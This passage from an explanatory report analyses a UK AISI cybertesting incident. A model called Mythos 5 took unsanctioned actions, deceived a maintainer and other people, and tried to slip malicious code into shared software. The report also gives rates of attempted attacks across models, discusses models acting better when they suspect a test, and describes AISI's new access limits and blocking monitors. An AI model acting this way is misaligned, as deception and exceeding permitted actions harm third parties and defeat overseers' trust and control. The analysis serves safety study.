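- Training may have taught the model to respect limits when it answers questions, without this carrying over to long and difficult tasks. If the feedback was correct, that would be goal misgeneralisation.
- Training may have rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when it got there by convenient false conclusions. In that case the feedback was at fault, and the failure is closer to specification gaming.

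AISI does not have the details of Anthropic's training that it would need to decide between them, and both could be true.

The instructions for the exercise contributed to the attack. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the model to the false conclusion that no permitted solution existed. AISI had also not told the models to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet activity, because this had not seemed necessary before. These errors do not fully explain the attack, since AISI saw similar behaviour in runs with correct instructions.

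#### How far the behaviour extends

AISI had expected the models to use the internet to download tools, but it says it did not anticipate the extent and severity of their misconduct. It had made no numerical forecast of misconduct, so the difference between what it expected and what happened cannot be calculated.

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

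The low figures for Anthropic's newer models are encouraging but hard to interpret. Those models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their conduct was being tested (Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of its attempts), and a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in real use. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have been more careful on the real internet, because in 89% of its attempts it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. The models that refrained also did so for different reasons. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack was out of bounds or harmful, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome.

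#### Harmful conduct and resulting harm

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and that these "impacted real people and organizations". AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) maintains that they caused no real-world harm. The two accounts are compatible. The maintainer had to deal with a deceptive proposal, other people received messages meant to trick them, and GitHub, which hosts the project, helped AISI remove what the model had left behind. The incident took up people's time and damaged trust, but nobody is known to have lost data or money or suffered damage to their systems.

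A system's conduct is harmful when it deceives people or exposes them to an unjustified risk. Resulting harm is what happens to those people. The conduct in this case was serious because the model tried to get dangerous code into software that other people use. Whether the attempt succeeded depended largely on the reviewer. If a busier or more trusting reviewer had accepted the code, people could have been harmed, but the model's conduct would have been the same.

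Conversely, a bad outcome does not by itself show that a system behaved badly. A mammography program may give a low score to a tumour that no radiologist would have seen either, and the woman may die of it. A robotaxi may brake as hard as possible and still hit someone.

As with Alice's risky dinner, the people who used the software were in danger before anyone knew whether the attack would succeed. An assessment made beforehand should include that danger, weighted by how likely the attack was to succeed and how much damage it would have done. If the assessment is of what actually happened, it should record that the attack failed.

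Official definitions depend mostly on the outcome. Under the OECD's distinction, an attempted attack that caused no actual harm would be a hazard. It would not be a serious incident under the EU's definition if none of the four results occurred. AISI nevertheless treated the attempt as a serious security incident and changed how it runs its tests, adding tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block actions in progress. It describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several of the cases, because it depended on individual people's vigilance.
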